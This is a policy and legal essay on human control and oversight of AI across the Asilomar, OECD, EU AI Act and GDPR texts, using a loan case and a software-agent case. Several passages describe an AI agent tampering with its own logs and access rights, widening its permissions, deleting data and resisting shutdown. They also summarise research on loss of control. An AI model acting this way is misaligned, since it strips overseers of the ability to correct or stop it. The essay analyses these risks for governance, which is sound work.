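# Human control and human oversight of AI in the Asilomar, OECD and EU texts

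## The documents, the basic terms and two test cases

Human control and human oversight both refer to the role people keep when an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes decisions or carries out tasks. Control is broader because it includes deciding whether to give a machine the task at all. Oversight means that people monitor a system already in use and can correct, override or stop it. Since 2017, researchers, ethics advisers and governments have included one or the other in principles, recommendations and laws. The Asilomar AI Principles, the earliest of these, use the word "control" and address the choice to delegate. The European and international texts that followed usually use "oversight", and usually aim to protect people affected by a particular decision. Whether that shift kept, moved or dropped an older worry that people might lose control of very capable systems depends on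 what each text covers and whom it binds.

### From Asilomar to the AI Act

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology, brought AI researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, noted that the meeting was the sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. The meeting produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), a list of 23 short statements with 5,720 signatures to date. In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers described how they distilled a first list from existing reports, surveyed the participants, had small groups rework the statements at the conference, and kept those that at least 90 per cent of the conference participants supported.

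Principle 16, the human control principle, concerns delegation, which means handing a decision or task to an AI system. It is in the middle of the list, under ethics and values. Separate principles in the last group, on longer-term issues, cover catastrophic risk and self-improving systems.

Europe's first contribution came a year later with the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, fifteen ethicists, lawyers and scientists who advise the European Commission. The statement called for a common ethical and legal framework and proposed a set of principles. The group counted the Asilomar list among the leading initiatives. In the same month, the Commission announced a new expert group and asked it for guidelines that would build on the ethics group's statement, according to a Commission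 release on Wired-Gov.

The resulting body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), had 52 members. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) in December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version the following April. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary page for that final version, lists seven requirements. The first, "Human agency and oversight", includes three models of oversight that differ in how closely a person follows the system's work.

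Weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in 2024, when "human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination". At that point OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union (EU).

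The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, entered into force in the summer of 2024. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise in December 2023, according to the legislative record at europeansources.info.

The Asilomar wording is also still used outside official texts. In March 2026 a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations issued the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeats the phrase about choosing how and whether to delegate. Hardin (2026) announced it for the institute in *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*.

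| Date | Text | Kind of force |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute, Asilomar AI Principles | Voluntary principles |
| 9 March 2018 | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, statement | Expert advice |
| 18 December 2018 | High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, draft guidelines | Consultation draft |
| 8 April 2019 | Expert Group, final guidelines | Voluntary guidelines |
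| 22 May 2019, revised 3 May 2024 | OECD, Recommendation on AI | Political commitment |
| 1 August 2024 | European Union, AI Act | Binding law, in stages |
| 4 March 2026 | Coalition declaration | Voluntary principles |

### Voluntary, political and binding

The Asilomar principles are voluntary, and anyone may sign them. A company that signs and then violates them risks its reputation, but the principles carry no penalty. Advice from an official expert body has no more legal force, but its reader is better placed to act on it. The European ethics group wrote for the Commission, which can propose laws, but made clear that its views were not the Commission's position. The Expert Group made the same disclaimer. It also described its draft as not legally binding and promised a mechanism through which organisations could voluntarily endorse the final guidelines.

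Governments that join an intergovernmental recommendation take on a greater commitment. The OECD explains that its recommendations are not legally binding but "represent a political commitment", and that other governments expect adherents to do their best. The OECD can also adopt decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain, but it did not adopt one for AI. A citizen therefore cannot sue a government on the basis of the AI recommendation. Any pressure to follow it comes from reporting. The responsible committee had to report to the OECD's Council after five years, and its report led to the 2024 revision.

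As an EU regulation, the AI Act is law. The last words of *Article 113* make it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable" in every member state, so companies and public bodies must obey it without waiting for a national law to implement it. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts this choice of binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of what regulators elsewhere have produced. She knows both kinds of text first-hand because she coordinated the Expert Group for the Commission.

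The Act is binding, but not all of it applies yet. It attaches its strictest duties for permitted uses, including human oversight, to what it calls high-risk AI systems. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The official reason was delay in the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need in order to comply. As of December 2026, a bank or an employer with a high-risk system therefore does not yet have to provide human oversight under the Act. The part on general-purpose AI models, however, has applied since 2 August 2025 under the amended *Article 113*. It includes separate safety duties for the most capable models, those "with systemic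 risk".

The broader provisions in these texts tend to be less binding. The Asilomar principle on human control applies to any decision that people might delegate to AI, but nobody is obliged to follow it. Companies will face penalties if they breach the oversight duty in the AI Act, but that duty covers only the systems that the legislators chose to list.

### Control before, during and after

People can control an AI system at three points. Before use, they decide whether to delegate tasks to it and, if so, which ones, within what limits and for what purpose. During use, they watch the system work and can step in. After a decision, they can review it, and anyone the decision has harmed can ask for reasons, contest the result and seek redress.

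Different people usually hold these powers. Managers, owners or legislators choose whether to delegate before the system is used, operators intervene, and the affected person can seek review by a complaints office or a court. The powers also fail in different ways. A choice to delegate is hardly free if every competitor has automated and refusal means going out of business. Intervention requires time and enough understanding to recognise a mistake. Review helps only with harm that somebody notices and can still undo.

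The later texts often combine the points. In a single paragraph on autonomy, the European ethics group asks that people be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" and that users be able to intervene or terminate a system. The OECD spreads the matter over three principles. It lists human agency and oversight as a safeguard for human rights and democratic values, puts the power to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm under safety, and puts information for people who want to challenge an output under transparency. The OECD's definition of a system's lifecycle also says that an organisation may decide to retire a system at any time while it is running, so an organisation that keeps a system running is still choosing to delegate.

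Definitions of control differ in the same way. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, defines control as the ability to oversee a system during use and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as setting goals and attaining them. A firm that could switch off its pricing system at any minute would have control in the first sense, but not in the second if the system were steadily pulling the firm away from the customers it set out to serve.

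### Two forms of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is active when the system resists or escapes correction, and passive when people hand over so much to the system that they stop exercising oversight they might have kept.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out three conditions for the active form. A system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity (with or without malice) to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system can come to oppose oversight through unintended behaviour as well as deliberate design. That study focuses on power-seeking systems because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than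 one that is merely unpredictable.

The 2026 safety report, published in February, found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at a level that would enable loss of control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited new research on behaviour that undermines control and on highly autonomous agents in cyber operations. It recommends tracking warning signs such as a system's ability to copy itself or to resist shutdown.

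The passive form can occur without the AI resisting control. Bengio and colleagues describe systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or which people have little incentive to oversee. Competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems encourage people to hand over decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a progression inside firms in which AI systems start with emails and office administration, go on to run projects and supervise departments, and end by managing supply chains that no person could manage. Once these systems set the pace of work, a firm needs more of them to keep up. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible on its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies, and hold that people could lose their influence over key institutions without any single leap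 in what AI can do.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two versions of this gradual account, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some weight, because dependence could level off well before anyone lost control if progress stalled or if institutions pushed back as the harms became visible. But it weakens the forecast more than the mechanism, since a single firm can become dependent on a system whatever happens to the rest of society.

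Active loss of control can be slow, as when a system widens its own access a little at a time, and passive loss can be sudden, as when a government hands over a whole function in one day. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) therefore treats the speed of the loss separately from who or what causes it. Writers disagree about how severe a loss of control must be for the term to apply. The 2026 safety report reserves it for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as a matter of degree, so that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence, as they have for a long time. The report's narrower definition excludes most everyday automation, while the broader one includes so much that a rule on credit scoring could count as protection against loss of control.

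### Case A, the refused loan, and case B, the software agent

Two invented cases show how these distinctions apply in practice. In case A, a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants. One applicant's score falls below the bank's threshold, and the bank turns her down. An employee may or may not have looked at her file before the bank sent the refusal.

All three points of control are easy to identify here. The bank's managers chose to buy the system and set the threshold. An employee, if there is one, can depart from the score. The applicant can ask for an explanation and a new review. The harm falls on an identifiable person, and the bank can undo much of it by granting the loan. Nothing in the case suggests that the system resists correction, and the bank could quickly return to human assessment. That would be harder if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to judge an application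 without a score. This would be a small-scale example of the passive form. The AI Act also clearly covers this case, because Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

In case B, a company gives an AI agent broad authority over its software systems. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out long series of actions towards a goal. This one can rewrite code, release updates, run the servers, and manage accounts and access rights. The company has told it to keep the service running and cut costs. It takes thousands of small steps a day, few of which are decisions about a particular person.

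The choice before use matters far more here because it determines what the agent can access. Engineers can read the logs and withdraw the agent's access while it works, but the agent also has authority over the logs and access rights, so if it came to resist correction, it could interfere with the means of correcting it. Review afterwards may come too late for data that the agent has deleted or copied elsewhere. Control could also be lost passively, since after two years the staff may no longer understand their own systems, and stopping the agent might stop the business. The Singapore Consensus notes that people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, and case B starts with a smaller voluntary decision of that kind by the company.

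The AI Act's oversight duties may not reach case B. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas of Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Running a company's software is not one of them, so whether the duties apply would depend on what the software is for. An agent that controlled safety equipment in a power network might qualify, but one that maintained a shopping site probably would not. If the model behind the agent counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on the company that gave the agent its authority.

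## The Asilomar principle of choosing how and whether to delegate

Principle 16, "Human Control", reads in full in the Future of Life Institute's published list: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems ..." It covers the choice people make before they use a system. How much control that gives them depends on who makes the choice and whether they can later reverse it.

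### What the sentence covers

The principle does not specify whether "humans" means a system's owner, the firm that runs it, a legislature or humanity as a whole. In case A, the refused loan, the bank's managers chose to hand credit scoring to a machine, and the applicant had no part in that choice. On a literal reading, the managers complied because they are human. Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, asked whether each person has to make this decision or whether a company can make it at the design stage, so that buyers accept it implicitly. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement, replied that the principle applies to the choices of both consumers and producers. He added that, ideally, people would at least know what they do not know about a machine's decisions. That may help a buyer, but the loan applicant neither made nor bought the scoring system.

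Choosing whether to delegate includes the option of refusing to use AI at all. Choosing how to delegate covers the limits on a system, its access to data and tools, and any human check on its results. The principle sets no standard for either choice, so a company that gives its agent every password has chosen how to delegate just as much as one that gives it none.

A credit refusal is clearly a decision, while many of the agent's actions in case B, such as restarting a server or rewriting a few lines of code, are less clearly decisions. But a series of these actions can determine something important, such as who in the company can still log in.

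The company in case B also chose the objectives, which were to keep the service running and cut costs. Principle 16 does not restrict the means or require the objectives to be good. A 2026 commentary from GARP, a professional association for risk managers, points out that a dictatorship could be "perfectly human-in-command", since the ruler would set the objective and the ministries would supervise the model.

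The sentence contains no duty to monitor a system, no power to stop it and no review of its decisions. It does not mention the people those decisions affect or give anyone a right. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for "human oversight" risk codifying vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control. Principle 16 has a similar problem, because its title is "Human Control" but its text covers only the choice of how and whether to delegate.

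Other Asilomar principles fill a few of the gaps. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. Principle 8 calls for explanations that a competent human authority can audit, but only for judicial decisions, so it doesn't cover a bank's decision to refuse a customer. Only principle 12 says that people should have a right to something, and that right concerns the data they generate.

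Bill Hibbard, who has written on AI safety and ethics, refused to sign the list for a related reason. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that the public needs to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, because otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the list's ambiguities reasonably. Hibbard did not apply this argument to principle 16, but it is relevant there because an applicant who does not know that a machine scored her cannot object to the bank's choice to delegate.

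### How the conference arrived at the wording

The organisers surveyed the attendees before the meeting and again after the small groups had done their work. In several cases the groups had produced competing versions of the same principle, so the final survey measured support for each version. The 90 per cent threshold applied to this final survey. The Future of Life Institute's account omits the losing versions, so it does not show whether principle 16 had a competing version.

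Confidentiality may explain the gap. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it, and the Future of Life Institute posted talks only with the speaker's approval. One variant did appear in print, in Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), where the principle has humans delegating "positions" to AI systems. This is more likely a copying error than a remnant of a draft about jobs, because the interview came out three months after the conference and another in the same series, published the same day, has "decisions".

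Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, described most of the proposed principles as "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). Participants discussed and reworded them over lunch. Reactions ranged from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and he heard that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". People can argue over a sentence and still approve it by a large majority if each of them finds some reading of it acceptable. The threshold therefore shows that at least nine in ten participants accepted the wording of principle 16, but not that they agreed on who "humans" were. Greene told Conn that the challenge was to make principles general enough for agreement and specific enough not to be empty.

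Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the process itself. They compare it with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists drew up safety rules for their own research, and argue that both meetings let experts define the problem while the public waited for the answer. The 2017 conference was by invitation only, though its participants also included economists, lawyers and ethicists, which weakens the comparison a little. But the AI researchers and company leaders who attended would be making many of the choices that principle 16 leaves to "humans", and nobody was there specifically to represent the loan applicant.

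### Its place among the other principles

Principle 16 appears under "Ethics and Values" rather than "Longer-term Issues", which suggests that its main purpose is not to guard against losing control of very capable systems.

The verbs also suggest a more modest purpose. Most of the principles, including principle 16, use "should", and only three use "must". One of these protects liberty when AI processes personal data, and the other two are in the longer-term group. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation for catastrophic and existential risks. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could escalate rapidly. Principle 22 is the closest the list comes to a rule against loss of control, but it requires safety and control measures rather than the human choice about delegation in principle 16.

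When Gizmodo asked about principle 16, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, described sitting for an hour in a traffic jam caused by a mudslide while Google Maps kept showing a 48-minute trip. Because he was still steering the car, he could ignore the directions, and he eventually drove home another way. He argued that people should pay attention to which decisions they delegate and which they want to keep.

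The group heading is weak evidence on its own, however. "Ethics and Values" also contains principle 10, on value alignment, which says that the goals and behaviour of "highly autonomous" systems should be assured to match human values throughout their operation. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, described value alignment as "just a fancy way of saying" that people should retain control of their robots. So at least one signatory saw the concern about losing control in this group, but under a different principle.

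Principle 17, on non-subversion, assumes that somebody controls a highly advanced system and states that the resulting power should respect and improve the social and civic processes on which society depends. This partly answers the point about dictatorship, which principle 16 leaves open.

In case B, the company satisfies principle 16 on the day it installs the agent. If the agent later switches off the backups to save money, that failure falls under principle 10. If the agent starts to improve or copy itself, principle 22 might apply, but only if someone designed it to do so. Principle 16 seems intended as a general rule about who delegates decisions, with most of the protection against runaway systems left to other principles. It is still relevant to passive loss of control, in which decisions pass to machines without anyone deciding that they should.

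In 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* tied the delegation wording more closely to the fear of losing control. It places the wording directly after the sentence "Humanity must remain in control" and drops the phrase about human-chosen objectives. The declaration also goes beyond a choice to delegate, since its next item demands that humans have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override AI systems. According to The Mainstream (2026), it also calls for mandatory off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until the public approves and scientists confirm that it can be safe.

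### Greene's two objections

Greene told Conn that it was "not clear what it would mean to violate that rule". People create AI systems, so any decision a system makes is in some sense delegated by a person. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own discussion of principle 16, treats this as one of the most important questions about the principle. If Greene is right, no system could violate the principle. Nothing the loan scorer or the software agent does would count as a breach, because people built both.

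An AIhub article about the word "autonomous" gives the objection some support. It argues that attributing a failure to a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions behind its training, permissions and deployment. But those decisions show only that people are responsible for the system, not that anyone chose to give it a particular decision.

Greene suggested a narrower reading, on which machines may make only those decisions that people have chosen to delegate to them. Violations are then easy to describe. In case A, suppose the bank bought the score as advice for its staff, who gradually stopped departing from it. The machine now decides who gets a loan, although no manager ever decided that it should. In case B, the agent might use its authority over access rights to give itself access to the payroll system. The company made that possible without choosing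 it. Such violations would be hard to prove, because an outsider could tell whether a delegation was deliberate only if somebody had kept a record, and principle 16 does not require records.

Greene's other objection concerns flexible systems. He began with a walking robot, whose operator is content to let it choose where each foot lands as long as no step conflicts with a higher-level command. Delegating to a capable assistant, by contrast, depends on unstated background assumptions. An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody, break the law or spend all the company's money on something trivial. With a machine that can act in open-ended ways, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

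This problem is mostly absent from Case A. The scoring system can only produce a number, so the bank has delegated only the ranking of applicants. A smaller version of the problem remains in how the model weighs each fact about an applicant. The bank may see those weights as details, like the robot's footsteps, but one of them may be the reason an applicant did not get the loan.

Case B is very close to what Greene described. An order to keep the service running and cut costs does not include instructions to keep the only copy of the customer records, or to avoid locking out an engineer whose updates keep causing faults. The company can add prohibitions, but it cannot think of all of them. It can also restrict what the agent can do, for example by withholding access to the records or requiring an employee's approval for every deletion. These restrictions belong to the "how" of principle 16,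 and they work even if the agent has none of a sensible employee's background assumptions.

The restrictions also make the agent less useful, and the company gave it broad authority because it wanted an agent that could solve problems unaided. Worse, this agent manages the access rights that the restrictions depend on. Greene's question therefore has a fairly good answer for systems with narrow permissions, but the answer gets weaker as permissions widen. He liked the spirit of the principle but expected it to be "especially hard to implement" once systems became more flexible.

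### Speed, attention, blame and trust

Yampolskiy doubted that much control was left to protect, telling Conn that people had in many ways already surrendered it. He said AI systems made over 85 per cent of stock trades and ran power plants, electricity grids and traffic lights, among other things. People are too slow for tasks such as algorithmic trading and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. In his view, they accept the machine's control as long as it decides as they would with enough intelligence, data and time, and they want to step in only when its decisions diverge from theirs. Recognising those cases is the unsolved problem of value alignment.

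Speed is not a problem in case A, since a loan application can wait a day for a person to read it. Recognising a bad decision is harder, because the bank finds out when a borrower it accepted fails to repay but never learns whether the woman it refused would have repaid. Both parts of Yampolskiy's argument apply in case B. Nobody can read thousands of steps a day before they take effect, and the company may not learn that the agent's judgement differs from its own until something breaks.

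John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted humans in the loop until there was evidence that leaving them out was more often beneficial. Conn gave the example of aircraft whose automation flies better than some pilots. Havens answered that the most dangerous arrangement is to have people sit beside a system that works 99 per cent of the time, because six hours or six weeks may pass before anything goes wrong. He still concluded that it "has to be humans delegating first", with continued training. Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, preferred to have the automation fly the aircraft by default and let the pilot take over, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*.

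Principle 16 lets people choose either arrangement. Havens's warning applies to the bank employee who approves a long run of sensible scores, and more strongly to engineers who watch the agent's logs while it performs well for months. If their attention fades, as later research on human overseers suggests it will, the company cannot rely on them to make up for a careless initial choice.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought that how much meaningful control people need depends on the kind of decision, and that they don't need it over everything. To explain his concern about responsibility in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he compared a driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car with an AI driver that makes the same move. Nobody blames the human driver, who had no time to think, but the AI's response was fixed beforehand by its programming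 or training, so the injury begins to look premeditated.

On this reasoning, case A is easier to judge than the decision of a tired loan officer. The managers set the threshold in advance and knew that everyone below it would be refused, so they are answerable for the refusal. The comparison works less well in case B. The company decided in advance to trust the agent, but nobody decided to have it delete a particular database, and the agent's developer and the company could each blame the other. A record of who delegated what would help settle the dispute, which is a practical reason to take principle 16 seriously even where people cannot supervise every step.

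In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), Schneider, a philosopher then at the University of Connecticut, did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than they are if they delegated decisions to it, because traditional methods of verification seem to fail for such a system. It could keep rewriting its own code, and people might not understand even the original program. She was also unsure that kill switches or confinement would work, though she thought them better than nothing. One of her suggestions was to enhance some humans so that they could follow what the machine was doing.

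The scoring system in case A is hard to interpret but not smarter than the bank's staff, who can test it on old applications. For the agent in case B, Schneider's point about code matters well before superintelligence. If the agent can change the software it runs on, the tests the company ran before installation may no longer apply to it. The managers' informed choice would then have been about an earlier version of the system.

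### Delegation that nobody can take back

Principle 16 does not specify how long the choice must remain open. Suppose the company in case B hands over its systems freely and with good information, and two years later finds that it cannot take them back. It did choose how and whether to delegate, but it is harder to say whether it still has control.

People often make irrevocable choices. Someone who sells a house has exercised control over it, although she cannot undo the sale. If the agent still does what the company wants, the company has control in the sense that it sets goals and attains them. On this view, being unable to reverse a delegation is a risk that people may accept, like any other.

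The comparison with the house fails because the seller no longer needs the house, whereas the company depends on its software every day. If the company decides next year that security matters more than costs, it cannot make the agent follow the new priority. The agent would keep pursuing an objective that humans chose but have since abandoned. Under principle 16, the company's future managers should also choose whether to delegate. An irrevocable delegation leaves them no choice, so it satisfies the principle only for the managers who make it. Since the principle refers to "humans" in general and not only to those who decide first, the better reading is that the choice should stay open, although the text does not settle this.

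The GARP commentary sets a stricter test. The people in command must know what they are delegating, limit its purpose and scope, notice material changes, intervene before irreversible actions and be able to revoke the authority at once. A system that can widen its own permissions or carry on after revocation "is not under command, however many approval screens surround it". The bank in case A could meet these conditions with some effort. The company in case B fails the scope condition from the first day, because the agent manages its own access.

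Taking back a delegation is also different from undoing what the system has done. The company might cut off the agent in a minute and still have lost the data that the agent deleted. Or it might be able to repair everything the agent did, but no longer be able to operate without it. Requiring approval before deletions would help with lost data but would not reduce dependence. To avoid dependence, the company needs staff who still understand the systems and a way to run them without the agent. Switching the agent off for a day every few months would test whether the company could still choose not to delegate.

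Even in case A, where the bank can still grant the loan after a review, the applicant may by then have lost the flat she wanted to buy.

People may be unable to reverse a decision to delegate to much more capable systems. Yampolskiy told Conn that intelligence and control are inversely related and that people will lose all control over superintelligent systems when these appear. Schneider was less certain. If Yampolskiy's prediction is right, people could exercise control only by deciding whether to build such a system and delegate anything to it. The word "whether" in principle 16 would then matter most for superintelligent systems, which other principles in the list address.

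## The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

Principle 16 leaves the choice to delegate with whoever is in a position to make it. European data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, focuses instead on the person the decision affects. Long before Asilomar, it gave people some protection against decisions that a machine alone makes about them. That protection is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The Expert Group later cited Article 22 in its guidelines.

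### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France legislated first, with its law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. The law resulted from an outcry in 1974, when *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as Safari, to link the files that different public bodies held on citizens. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined someone's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

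A French bank could therefore use a computer to profile its customers, as long as it did not base any refusal on the profile alone. The rule protected people from being judged only by their recorded data and did not address the risk of machines resisting their operators.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the whole EU. Member states had to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The right covered decisions that had legal effects for the person or significantly affected them. The directive allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, subject to conditions that protected the person's interests, such as letting them put their point of view.

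When the European Commission presented a revised draft of the directive in 1992, it warned that human decision-makers may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective and incontrovertible. They might then abdicate their responsibility. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even when it is wrong. The drafters thus already doubted that involving a human would be enough, although Article 15 covered only decisions made without human involvement.

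Because a directive leaves the details to national law, the right differed between countries. In the United Kingdom, for instance, people had to send a company written notice to stop it from making such decisions about them. The GDPR, which was adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018, replaced these national versions with a single rule. It dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate personal aspects, added an exception for explicit consent, and listed human intervention among the safeguards.

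The EU adopted the GDPR nine months before the Asilomar meeting. European advisers and legislators therefore already had a rule about human involvement in individual decisions about individual people when they later wrote about AI. Their focus on such decisions need not have come from a narrower reading of the Asilomar wording.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It need not involve AI, so a simple formula in a spreadsheet would count.

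A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a housing benefit. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, issued the main guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision may qualify if it could substantially affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Case A, the refused loan, needs no such analysis because the GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

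Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Working Party read it as a general prohibition, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, later agreed. The bank therefore needs a valid ground before it automates any refusal, even if no applicant knows about Article 22. If the article gave only a right to object, the bank could automate every refusal and act only when an applicant objected.

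A solely automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

A bank would most naturally rely on the contract ground, but under the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary", an automated decision does not qualify if the bank could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. A lender with thousands of applications an hour has a better case than a small bank whose staff could read every file. Consent is hard to use because it must be freely given, and an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to automated scoring has little real choice.

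When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. A company may use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest that a law recognises.

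The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people that such automated decisions exist and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. This partly meets Hibbard's demand for transparency.

### What counts as human involvement

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies may be tempted to put an employee at the end of an automated process and claim that the article no longer applies. The Working Party's guidelines warn companies against "fabricating" human involvement and treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

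Suppose the bank in case A employs someone to confirm refusals. She sees the score but not the application, has a minute for each file, and needs a manager's permission to override the score. Although she confirms every refusal, her involvement cannot meet the test because she lacks both the information and the authority. If the bank gave her the full file, enough time and the power to approve the loan, the refusal could become a human decision informed by a score.

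The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a dispute of this kind in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

Operators may also have the authority to override a system but not use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, pointed out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right. Others feel unqualified to challenge it. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though a person made the final decision.

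One of its examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's recommendation. Police work of this kind falls under a separate directive, not the GDPR, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than a breach of Article 22.

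The EDPS proposed a presumption of automation where operators rely heavily on recommendations, under which the organisation would treat the system as if it decided by itself and design the oversight accordingly. This goes further than the Working Party's test, and the EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. But the presumption would help with proof, because an outsider cannot easily tell a reviewer who agrees with the score from one who defers to it. A low override rate does not settle the question, since staff would also rarely override a good score. The Working Party advised organisations to record how far, and at what stage, humans take part, and such records would provide somewhat better evidence.

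The test still leaves a gap. If the bank employs a competent reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file, Article 22 no longer applies, and the applicant loses her right under it to have the decision reviewed. She may then have less protection against a hurried reviewer who relied on the score than against a decision based on the score alone. She keeps her other data protection rights, such as the rights to access her data and have errors corrected, but these do not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan.

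### The credit-scoring cases and the refused loan

The gap would have been much larger if companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The Court of Justice ruled on whether they could in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay by comparing them with groups who have similar characteristics. It supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decision, since the lenders decided whether to grant loans.

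The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court observed that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. It asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

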